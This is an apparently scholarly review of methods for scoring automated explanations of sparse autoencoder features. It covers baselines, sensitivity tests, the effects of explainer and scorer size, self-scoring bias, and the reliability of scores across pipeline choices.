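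Chen proposes that researchers publish every score next to the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, tested on the same items and picked from a set of rules chosen in advance. Chen also proposes repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. Under this proposal, a score counts as evidence for the explanation if it is higher than the best rule's score and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

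Chen met this standard by cutting 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the strongest token at a random position. On 49 features, the best fixed position for all features gave a correlation of only 0.015. With the right explanations, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers, scored 0.331 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194. With shuffled explanations, they scored 0.013 and 0.019. For fuzzing, Chen suggests copying the pattern of marks from activating excerpts onto non-activating ones, which would make any rule based only on the marks useless, but nobody has tested this yet.

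It is less clear whether the cues have led researchers to wrong conclusions. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the new excerpts were also longer and included more random text. The two sets ranked the 49 features similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, which is mildly reassuring but comes from one scorer and one SAE. When Chen tried the same analysis on artificial rankings, it reliably detected a distortion only when the cue determined about 70% of the ranking.

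Chen also tested the question from the invented case on real features. Neuronpedia has two to four explanations for each of the 49 features, and the same explanation won on both sets of excerpts for 36 of them. The winner changed for the other 13, but two halves of the same set disagreed about as often. With around 10 to 25 excerpts per feature, the test was too noisy to show whether the choice of excerpts or chance decided the winner.

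Chen found that the current Delphi code uses the same random seed to select the examples for the explainer and the examples for the test, so the explainer had already been given 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts for each feature. This overlap makes the test easier, but its effect on scores is unknown. If the scorer accepted these 10 excerpts 10 percentage points more often than the other 40, the balanced accuracy would be 0.01 too high, which is as large as several of the differences between prompts.

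### Text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature

Even a carefully balanced test usually starts from excerpts from an existing corpus. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* instead tests features on newly generated text. The study gives GPT-4.1 mini 15 examples that activate a feature and asks for new samples that share their common traits and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new samples that activate it.

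The prompt deliberately leaves out the explanation. In preliminary experiments, including one made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general. Leaving it out also means that low sensitivity can't be caused by a badly written explanation.

The main analysis uses an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and compares sensitivity with the explanation score from SAEBench. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had enough examples and still fired when the study shortened those examples to about 20 tokens. Most of these features had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and the explanation score was only 0.24.

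| Features with an explanation score of at least 0.9 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 100% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| Sensitivity of 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity of zero | 8 | 0.6% |

Three of the eight features at the bottom may be artefacts of the generated text, as noted earlier. That explanation is less plausible for the other rows. In a blind check, human raters compared real activating examples with 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature. They rated 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, close to the 83% for actual activating text.

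A standard test can miss such features because of how researchers choose its excerpts. Suppose a feature fires on only one in five mentions of watermelons. Every activating excerpt in the test mentions watermelons, and hardly any random excerpt does, so the explanation "watermelons" gets a nearly perfect score. The test would also need excerpts that mention watermelons without activating the feature. The generated texts that fail to activate it are hard negatives of this kind, and researchers can produce them for any feature, even when near misses are rare in the corpus.

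Low sensitivity may still arise either because the feature responds to an arbitrary subset of a concept, as it would under feature absorption, or because it depends on something that neither GPT-4.1 mini nor the human raters noticed in the examples. In the second case, a better explanation exists.

The proportions in the table apply only to the roughly one-fifth of sampled features that remained after selection. Those that dropped out included rare features and features that need more than a few words of context. Explanations of features that depend on distant context are especially likely to leave out a condition, so misleadingly high scores could be more common among these features. However, about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the target word. These texts failed more often, which makes some features look less sensitive than they are.

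The opposite disagreement also occurs, where features have high sensitivity but low explanation scores. The study found that most of these features looked interpretable, and it attributes their low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. SAEBench uses only four activating excerpts per feature, so a couple of wrong answers are enough to give an interpretable feature a low score.

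## How large the explainer and the scorer are

A feature's score depends on the explainer and scorer models even when the prompt, the shown examples and the test examples are fixed. A stronger explainer may write a better explanation, while a stronger scorer can only make more accurate predictions from the same explanation. Upgrading both models together, as Boggust and colleagues did in their GPT-4o rerun, makes it impossible to separate these effects.

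### Early results

Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that more capable explainers wrote neuron explanations that scored higher on average. GPT-4's explanations still scored below those of human contractors, and both scored poorly in absolute terms.

In July 2024, EleutherAI ran a similar comparison on features from an SAE for GPT-2. Language models explained 350 features and one of the researchers explained 35. Better models wrote better explanations, and open models did somewhat worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Thirty-five features are too few to support EleutherAI's description of human and model explanations as similar. If scores varied as much as in the later test bed, a gap of up to about 0.06 between the human and a model could be due to chance.

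EleutherAI also gave the same explanations to scorers of different sizes. Detection and fuzzing scores both depended on the scorer's size, but features that did well with one scorer tended to do well with another. EleutherAI therefore suggests that researchers could estimate a calibration curve to convert one scorer's results into another's.

### Separating the two roles

The current version of the paper by Paulo and colleagues compares explainers in one table, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, and scorers in another, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The medians are below.

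| Model | Fuzzing, as explainer | Detection, as explainer | Simulation, as explainer | Fuzzing, as scorer | Detection, as scorer | Simulation, as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| A human (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 | – | – | – |

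The 70B results are the same in both roles because they come from the same run. The 8B results should differ, since the 8B model writes the explanations in one experiment and scores them in the other. Yet all three medians match, as do the quartiles for fuzzing and detection, which looks like a copying error.

The paper's first version, from October 2024, supports that reading. It has separate results for the 8B model as scorer and for a run in which the 8B model was both explainer and scorer. Interquartile ranges are in brackets.

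| Score | Explainer | 70B scores | 8B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) |
| | 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) |
| Detection | 70B | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.69 (0.59–0.79) |
| | 8B | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.67 (0.57–0.77) |

The original table doesn't list the scorer for the 8B model's explanations, but according to the text, the bigger model scored them. The 0.70 in the current version is therefore the 8B model's score as explainer, and its fuzzing and detection scores as scorer should probably be 0.69. The first version's table has no simulation column, so it is unclear whether the 0.26 is for the 8B model as explainer or as scorer.

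For these two models, the effects of the explainer and the scorer can be separated. Using the 8B model as explainer lowers the median fuzzing score by 0.06, and using it as scorer lowers the score by 0.07. Each drop is about a quarter of the difference in score between a standard explanation and a random one. Both are also larger than the effect of changing the prompt, the number of examples or the sampling method in the same test bed.

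### A small scorer compresses the scores

Using the 8B model in both roles costs 0.09 in fuzzing, less than the 0.13 one would get by adding the separate losses. A simple model accounts for most of the difference. Suppose the small scorer gives the same answer as the large one on a share $k$ of the excerpts and guesses on the rest. Its scores then move towards chance in proportion:

$$s_{\text{8B}} - 0.5 = k\,(s_{\text{70B}} - 0.5)$$

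The medians for the 70B model's explanations give $k = 0.19/0.26 \approx 0.73$ for fuzzing and $0.19/0.24 \approx 0.79$ for detection. With $k$ fixed at these values, the formula comes close to the other results with the 8B scorer.

| Result with the 8B scorer | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 70B's explanations, lower quartile | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fuzzing, 70B's explanations, upper quartile | 0.76 | 0.77 |
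| Fuzzing, 8B's explanations, median | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Detection, 70B's explanations, lower quartile | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Detection, 70B's explanations, upper quartile | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Detection, 8B's explanations, median | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A small scorer should therefore also shrink the differences researchers are trying to measure. The fuzzing gap of 0.04 between quantile and top sampling would be about 0.03 with the 8B model as scorer. The spread across features narrows proportionally less, from 0.19 to 0.16, so a study with the small scorer would need about a third more features to detect the same difference between two settings.

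When the smaller 8B model writes the explanations and the 70B model scores them, the lower quartile of fuzzing scores falls by 0.07 and the upper quartile by 0.05, so the loss isn't concentrated among the features that are easiest to explain.

Because of this compression, absolute scores from studies with different scorers aren't comparable. The same explanations can get a median score of 0.69 from the 8B model and 0.76 from the 70B model. EleutherAI's idea of a calibration curve looks feasible for medians, since one multiplier fits reasonably well here, but researchers would need to check the multiplier for each pair of scorers and each kind of test.

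### Explainers stronger than Llama 3.1 70B

Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer changed the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01 each, and one rose while the other fell. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. They add that they had optimised the prompt and setup for Llama, and that Claude might have written better explanations with a prompt tuned for it.

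This is a serious limitation because the comparison favors one explainer. A fairer test would tune the prompt separately for each explainer on one set of features, then compare the explainers on another. Nobody appears to have done this for SAE features. Evidence from other prompts is mixed on when larger explainers stop producing better explanations. In FADE's comparison, GPT-4o's explanations scored clearly higher on clarity than those of a 70B Llama model.

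A weaker scorer could also hide an improvement in the explanations. The 70B model's explanations scored 0.06 higher in fuzzing than the 8B model's when the 70B model was the scorer, but only 0.02 higher when the 8B model was. Similarly, Claude's explanations might contain detail that a 70B scorer can't use. Having Claude score its own explanations would test this possibility. Claude did score the 70B model's explanations, and gave them the same median fuzzing score as the 70B model did, so a stronger scorer didn't raise the median for those.

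The features may also limit the scores. A human explainer reached 0.75 and 0.74, no better than Llama, which would make sense if many features have no short description that covers their weak activations. But people who write sensible explanations may not be trying to help a scorer classify excerpts. EleutherAI makes this point about its own human explanations and suggests that explanations people find good may need different measures.

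Fuzzing and detection scores may level off before explanations stop improving. The simulation score rises from 0.29 for Llama 70B's explanations to 0.36 for the human's. If simulation scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across features, and the human's 100 features are a random sample of the test bed, that gap is roughly 2.6 standard errors. The embedding scores in the paper's first version follow the same order, with 0.64 for Llama 8B, 0.67 for Llama 70B, 0.70 for Claude and 0.71 for the human. This agreement adds only a little evidence, because embedding is the weakest guide to quality of the four scores. Still, it is too early to conclude from the fuzzing scores that nothing can explain features better than a 70B model from 2024.

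### Stronger scorers and harder tests

How much a stronger scorer helps depends on the test. With Claude as scorer, the median simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, while fuzzing stayed at 0.76 and detection fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so a capable model has more to get right. Chen's comparison of the commercial model Jev with Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this. Jev's lead in simulation disappeared when Chen shuffled the explanations, so the lead came from using the explanations better.

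Fuzzing can also be too hard for a scorer. In EleutherAI's early experiments, the scorer failed badly at recognising incorrectly marked excerpts, even though the marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task exceeded the model's ability and proposed testing better models and more worked examples. A low score may then mean that the scorer hasn't understood the task.

The fall of 0.02 in detection with Claude is within the noise, but it illustrates another problem with comparing scorers. Balanced accuracy depends on how readily a model answers yes. Two scorers may rank excerpts in the same order, from most to least likely to activate the feature, and still get different scores because one requires a closer match before it answers yes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reduces this problem by recording the log odds of "Yes" over "No" for every excerpt and calculating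 the area under the curve. Only the ranking affects this measure, so a scorer that is uniformly more cautious gets the same score.

Model size seems to matter less for embedding scores. Paulo and colleagues normally use an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion didn't significantly improve the scores. They consider embedding scoring under-investigated.

It is also cheaper to use the strongest model as the explainer than as the scorer. The explainer runs once per feature, while the scorer runs 40 times if it is shown 200 test excerpts five at a time. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $3,400. At the prices Paulo and colleagues used a few months later, scoring a million features by fuzzing, with 100 examples each, would cost $62,000 with Claude and about $6,800 with Llama 70B, which gave the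 same median. These prices are out of date, but the scorer still reads far more text than the explainer.

The choice of scorer is harder for simulation. Claude makes better use of explanations here, but even the cheaper form of simulation, which predicts all tokens in one pass, would have cost $315,000 per million features. This form also needs the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models don't supply. Predicting token by token doesn't need these probabilities, but costs about seven times as much.

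### When one model does both jobs

In the default pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B scores its own explanations, so it may favour its own writing. This is a danger when a model simply rates an explanation, as GPT-4o does in *ScopeSAE*. Detection and fuzzing are less prone to this bias because the recorded activations determine the right answers. If the explainer and the scorer share a wrong idea about a feature, the scorer's predictions will usually still be wrong.

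A subtler risk is that a model might interpret its own wording more accurately than another model or a person would. Suppose an explainer generates "words of transition" for a feature that fires on "however" and "although", but not on "then" or "next". The same model, used as the scorer, might apply the phrase only to the first two words, while another model or a person would apply it to all four. The score would be accurate for that explainer and scorer, but too high as a measure of what a reader could learn from the explanation.

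The four combinations of Llama models give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If a model gains a bonus $b$ when it scores its own explanations, and the effects otherwise add up, then

$$s_{70,70} + s_{8,8} - s_{70,8} - s_{8,70} = 2b$$

where the first subscript is the explainer and the second the scorer. The left side is 0.04 for fuzzing and 0.02 for detection, so the bonus would be about 0.02 and 0.01. Compression by the small scorer explains part of this, which makes the true bonus probably smaller. However, the two models belong to the same family and may share habits of wording, in which case all four combinations include some of the bonus and the estimate is too low.

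Even a bonus of 0.02 could affect comparisons between explainers. With Llama as scorer, Claude's and Llama 70B's explanations score within 0.01 of each other, so a small bonus for Llama's own explanations could hide a small lead for Claude. The bonus matters less when comparing prompts or sampling methods, because both sides use the same explainer and scorer, and a constant bonus cancels out.

Paulo and colleagues also use one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in both roles for a score based on intervention. They raise a feature's activation while the language model writes, then measure how much more probable the explanation $z$ becomes to the scorer after it reads the resulting text:

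$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature raised})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Here the scorer assigns a probability to the wording of the explanation itself, so a preference for familiar phrasing would seriously distort either term alone. Subtracting one term from the other removes this distortion to the extent that the preference is the same for both texts. Shuffling the explanations between features is a further check, because the shuffled explanations have the same style but describe the wrong features.

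### Two models that test each other

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids self-scoring by having Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B score only each other's one-sentence explanations. It repeats its main comparison with the two models' roles swapped. "Bypass" training removes the dominant direction from the activations before training an SAE. The table shows how much this changes the average score of the 100 most important features against random text, with 95% intervals in brackets.

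| Language model | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.257 (0.196 to 0.313) | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.171 (0.119 to 0.225) | 0.082 (0.037 to 0.123) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.181 (0.123 to 0.235) | 0.074 (0.030 to 0.117) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.188 (0.139 to 0.237) | 0.093 (0.049 to 0.138) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.200 (0.136 to 0.267) | 0.113 (0.064 to 0.158) |
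| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.093 (−0.139 to −0.048) | −0.097 (−0.147 to −0.047) |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.040 (−0.079 to −0.001) | −0.038 (−0.079 to 0.004) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.007 (−0.030 to 0.045) | 0.030 (−0.015 to 0.074) |

The effect has the same direction in both columns for all eight language models, which is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on one particular pairing. The size of the effect varies much more. On GPT-2 the gain is five times as large with Qwen as explainer, and the average gain over the first five models is 0.20 in one column and 0.08 in the other.

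Most of that disagreement comes from the standard SAEs. Their important features on GPT-2 score 0.470, slightly below chance, with Qwen as the explainer, and 0.665 with Mistral. The bypass SAE scores 0.727 with Qwen and 0.715 with Mistral. Which pairing does better depends on the features. On 100 random features from the standard SAEs, the pairing with Qwen as the explainer scores higher for all eight language models, by 0.035 on average.

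The design can't show whether the explainer or the scorer is responsible, because both change at once. If $e$ is a model's contribution as explainer and $s$ its contribution as scorer, and the contributions simply add up, the difference between the two pairings is

$$(e_{\text{Qwen}} + s_{\text{Mistral}}) - (e_{\text{Mistral}} + s_{\text{Qwen}}) = (e_{\text{Qwen}} - e_{\text{Mistral}}) - (s_{\text{Qwen}} - s_{\text{Mistral}})$$

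If one model were better than the other by the same amount in both roles, the two pairings would score the same. Qwen's low score on GPT-2 could therefore mean that it explained these features poorly, or that Mistral applied its explanations poorly. To find out, the researchers would only need to have each model score the explanations it has already written. This would fill in the two missing combinations and show how much self-scoring raises the results.

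### Training an explainer instead of enlarging it

A small model might write better explanations if it were trained specifically for the task. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Transluce, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They report descriptions close in quality to a human expert's on automated measures. This suggests that the 8B explainer in the test bed, which was not fine-tuned, is weak at least partly because it lacks training on the task. However, the evidence is limited to neurons and to automated scores.

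Paulo and colleagues describe another method, by Kharlapenko and colleagues, in which the model under study explains its own features. The researchers ask the model what a placeholder word means and insert the feature's direction into the model's internal activity at that word. The model's continuation is the explanation. This method needs no examples, so researchers don't have to choose how to sample them, and it may take less compute than the standard pipeline.

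In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of example explanations, after which the models could describe features that were not in their training data. A model generally explained its own internals better than a different model did, even when the other model was considerably more capable. If this holds up, size is a poor guide to the best explainer for a given language model. But the training explanations came from existing interpretability methods, so a trained explainer could easily learn those methods' faults, such as describing only a feature's strongest activations.

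### Explainers that test and revise

An explainer can also improve an explanation by testing it. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revise it after seeing how the neuron responded. An agent extends this method by choosing its own experiments over many rounds. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", it could write "please stop", see no activation, and narrow its explanation. A larger model that sees only the original excerpts would have to guess whether the feature fires on phrases like this.

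The agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* did no better than Delphi's single answer, and *SAGE* gained little from extra candidate explanations. The tests may partly explain this, since random non-activating text barely penalises explanations that are too broad, and experiments should help most with narrowing those. EleutherAI proposed a pipeline that first has the model explain its own features, which takes little compute, and then sends an agent only the features where those explanations disagree with the standard explainer's.

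EleutherAI also suggested showing an explainer its earlier attempts and their scores so that it could improve on them. This makes the choice of scorer more important, because repeated attempts favour explanations that score well with that particular model, including wording that works only with it. They also favour lucky scores, more than a choice between two explanations does. If ten explanations are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.046 too high on average. The errors are partly shared if all ten are scored on the same excerpts, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed the difference between Llama 70B and Claude as explainers. Scoring the final explanation on fresh excerpts with a different model would guard against both problems.

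## How much score variation comes from the pipeline

The medians compared so far can't show whether a particular feature would keep its score under another reasonable pipeline. To test this, Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They conclude that pipeline choices account for more of the score variation than the SAE's architecture does.

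### The experiments

The study uses one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The main SAEs have about 16,000 and 65,000 features, respectively. Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models, writes the explanations by default and scores all of them. The prompt for writing an explanation normally contains the ten 32-token sequences from the Pile that activate the feature most strongly.

| What changes | Conditions |
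|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, cleaned web text (C4), Wikipedia, source code |
| Draw | Five random samples of ten sequences from each feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original explanation and three rewordings by Gemini Flash |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs |

The three architectures differ mainly in how they keep features sparse. A standard SAE penalises feature activity during training, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of tokens. A Matryoshka SAE also trains nested groups of features, so that each smaller group can reconstruct the model's activations by itself.

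The study keeps several settings from the earlier sections fixed. All the shown examples come from the top of the activation distribution, so it doesn't compare top with quantile sampling. The two explainers have similar capability, so it doesn't test the effect of explainer size. It also uses only one scorer. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, provides some evidence on changing the scorer. It replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two sets of scores correlated above 0.81 for every training method. Correlation ignores shifts in level, so a weaker scorer could still give lower scores overall.

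A side experiment tested a length limit, unlike the prompt studies discussed earlier. Restricting both explainers to ten words lowered simulation scores on Apertus-8B but had little effect on Pythia-160M.

### Measuring whether scores repeat

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

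Within-feature variance measures how much a feature's score changes across conditions. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score in all conditions, and about 0 if a feature's score under one condition gives no information about its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

Researchers have to estimate the two variances from a limited table of scores. For $k$ draws, the study uses the one-way version:

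$$\widehat{\text{ICC}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

Here $MS_W$ is the variance of a feature's scores around its own mean, averaged over features, and $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of those means across features. The estimate is negative when the feature means differ by less than the variation within features would produce by chance.

The study's other measure is the overlap between the $k$ highest-scoring features under two conditions, where $k$ is now the length of the list. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists and there are $N$ features in total, the overlap and its approximate chance level are

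$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_k^{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

Lift is the observed overlap between two lists divided by the overlap expected from random selection, so a lift of 1 matches random selection. For two lists of ten drawn from 267 features, nine shared features give an overlap of 9/11 and a lift of 43, while one shared feature gives a lift of 2.8.

### Which scores repeat

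The table gives the ICC for each change. Purity is adapted from the FADE measure of the same name.

| What changes | Language model | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
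| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia-160M | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Detection and simulation scores stay consistent when the explanation is reworded, and detection scores also stay consistent when the explainer changes. Neither score is consistent across corpora or across different samples from the same corpus. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it might have been unusually good at interpreting its own wording. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia-160M was 0.87 for detection and 0.80 for simulation, so this is not a serious concern for those two scores.

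Differences in content can lower the ICC across corpora, since a feature that responds to programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlap with the top ten on C4 no more than chance would predict. A feature's explanation can also change across corpora while its scores stay similar. One Apertus feature got explanations about headings on the Pile, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on source code, yet all its simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82.

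Fuzzing has a low ICC throughout, although its ICC across draws is the highest among the four scores. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but the problem is more likely in their particular fuzzing test. Their fuzzing scores average only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, whereas even the small 8B scorer in the test bed of Paulo and colleagues reached a median of 0.69. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few lasting differences between features to detect, and the ICC will be low even if fuzzing works well in general.

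The top-ten lists also need careful interpretation. On Pythia-160M, detection has an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but the top-ten lift of 2.56 corresponds to only one shared feature. Ties could explain this. The test uses ten activating and ten non-activating sequences with yes-or-no answers, so detection scores move in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation is also near 0.05, so about 250 features share a handful of values, and the choice among tied features at the top is arbitrary.

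The ICC is a ratio, so it depends on how much features differ from one another as well as how much each feature's score changes. On Apertus-8B, a feature's detection score typically changed by about 0.11 between corpora and 0.05 between draws, based on the published standard deviations. The ICC is still higher across corpora (0.41) than across draws (0.07) because features differed far more from one another in the corpus experiment.

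### What changes between draws

Van der Ben and colleagues introduce a draw as a new set of examples for the explainer with everything else held fixed, but their best illustration suggests that other things change too. Feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE responds to algebra, and the explainer described it in almost the same words every time.

| Draw | Explanation | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
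| 0 | Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1 | The same | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 2 | The same, but ending in "mathematical problem" | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | The same as draw 0 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Mathematical equations and algebraic expressions, often with several variables | −0.18 | 0.65 |

The printed explanations for draws 0, 1 and 3 are identical, but their simulation scores differ by up to 0.74. Wording can't be responsible, because paraphrases that differ more get consistent simulation scores when the test sequences stay fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test sequences. Each draw therefore changes the test sequences as well as the examples shown to the explainer, so the low ICC across draws largely measures test noise and is weak evidence that the explainer's examples matter.

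The same point applies to the high ICC across explainers, because both explainers' answers are apparently scored on the same test sequences. A feature with an easy set gets a high score twice, and this luck is included in what the ICC measures as lasting differences between features. On Pythia-160M, the total variance of detection scores is about 0.003 in both experiments. The ICC attributes 0.0021 of it to lasting differences when the explainer changes, but less than 0.0006 when the draw changes. Part of this gap may come from the different pools, since the draws sample from the top 100 sequences and the explainer experiment uses only the top ten. Still, most of the apparent stability across explainers seems to come from the shared test.

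The simulation test has a further problem. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation in the usual way, token by token, but their printed prompt asks for one number per text. If the experiments used that prompt, each score is a correlation over texts, with far fewer data points. The standard error of a correlation $r$ over $n$ independent points is roughly

$$\text{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

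For a true correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation expected from sampling error alone is 0.32 with ten texts and 0.22 with twenty. The observed standard deviations across features within a draw range from 0.21 to 0.35, so this sampling error could produce most of the spread. These results therefore shouldn't count as evidence against token-level simulation, which uses hundreds of predictions per feature.

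### Averages that are not stable

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that mean scores look stable and hide the instability of individual features. This holds for detection, but their appendix shows that it does not hold for simulation or purity across draws.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
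| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranges from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent sampling for each feature can't cause variation this large, because the mean of 239 features has a standard error of about 0.02. The variation is also nearly identical on two unrelated language models, so something must have affected all features in a draw in the same way on both models. One possible cause is a random seed that picks the same ranks from every feature's top 100 sequences, which would give some draws an easier mix of strong and weaker sequences than others. Van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss the pattern.

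This also makes the one-way ICC the wrong tool for these two scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that it is misleading when whole sets of measurements shift together. They recommend reporting two other versions in that case:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

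Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the common shift and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. The agreement version counts the shift as an error, while the consistency version excludes it and measures only how well features keep their relative positions.

In the published figures for simulation on Pythia-160M, the average variance within a draw is 0.072 and the variance of the five draw means is 0.057, so the common shift makes up roughly 44% of the total. Combining these numbers with the reported ICC of −0.02 gives rough estimates of 0.07 for the agreement ICC and 0.12 for the consistency ICC. On Apertus-8B, the consistency ICC is about 0.04. The shift therefore accounts for the negative values, which van der Ben and colleagues interpret as rankings less consistent than chance. The scores are still unreliable with the shift removed, because the features'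 ranking mostly changes from one draw to the next.

### The variance shares and the effect of architecture

The main claim, that pipeline choices matter more than architecture, is based on a statistical model that divides the variance in scores among the five things that change. The appendix gives the percentage for each.

| Score | Language model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
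|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pythia-160M | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| | Apertus-8B | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Simulation | Pythia-160M | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| | Apertus-8B | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia-160M | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| | Apertus-8B | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia-160M | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| | Apertus-8B | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The main text attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the draw, compared with 50% in the appendix, and its highest figure for architecture is 11%, compared with 15%. In both, pipeline choices account for far more of the variance than architecture does.

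A bigger difficulty is that the percentages in each row add up to about 100, which leaves no share for lasting differences between features, although the model has a term for them. The table therefore shows only how the five sources compare with one another, not whether the pipeline's effect is large compared with real differences between features.

Even that comparison is doubtful, because it seems to compare the noise in individual features' scores with the gap between the averages of whole SAEs. The noise will usually be larger even when the gap is real. In the published equation, a draw adds the same amount to every feature's score. But the mean detection scores of the five Pythia draws differ by at most 0.018, and the variance between those means is only about 1% of the total. A share of 20% must therefore include changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the mean. Architecture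 can't contribute in that way, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so only differences between averages count.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compare the architectures using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On Pythia-160M, the largest effect is −0.44, for Matryoshka against standard SAEs on simulation. For the same pair, d is only 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity, and no architecture does best on every score.

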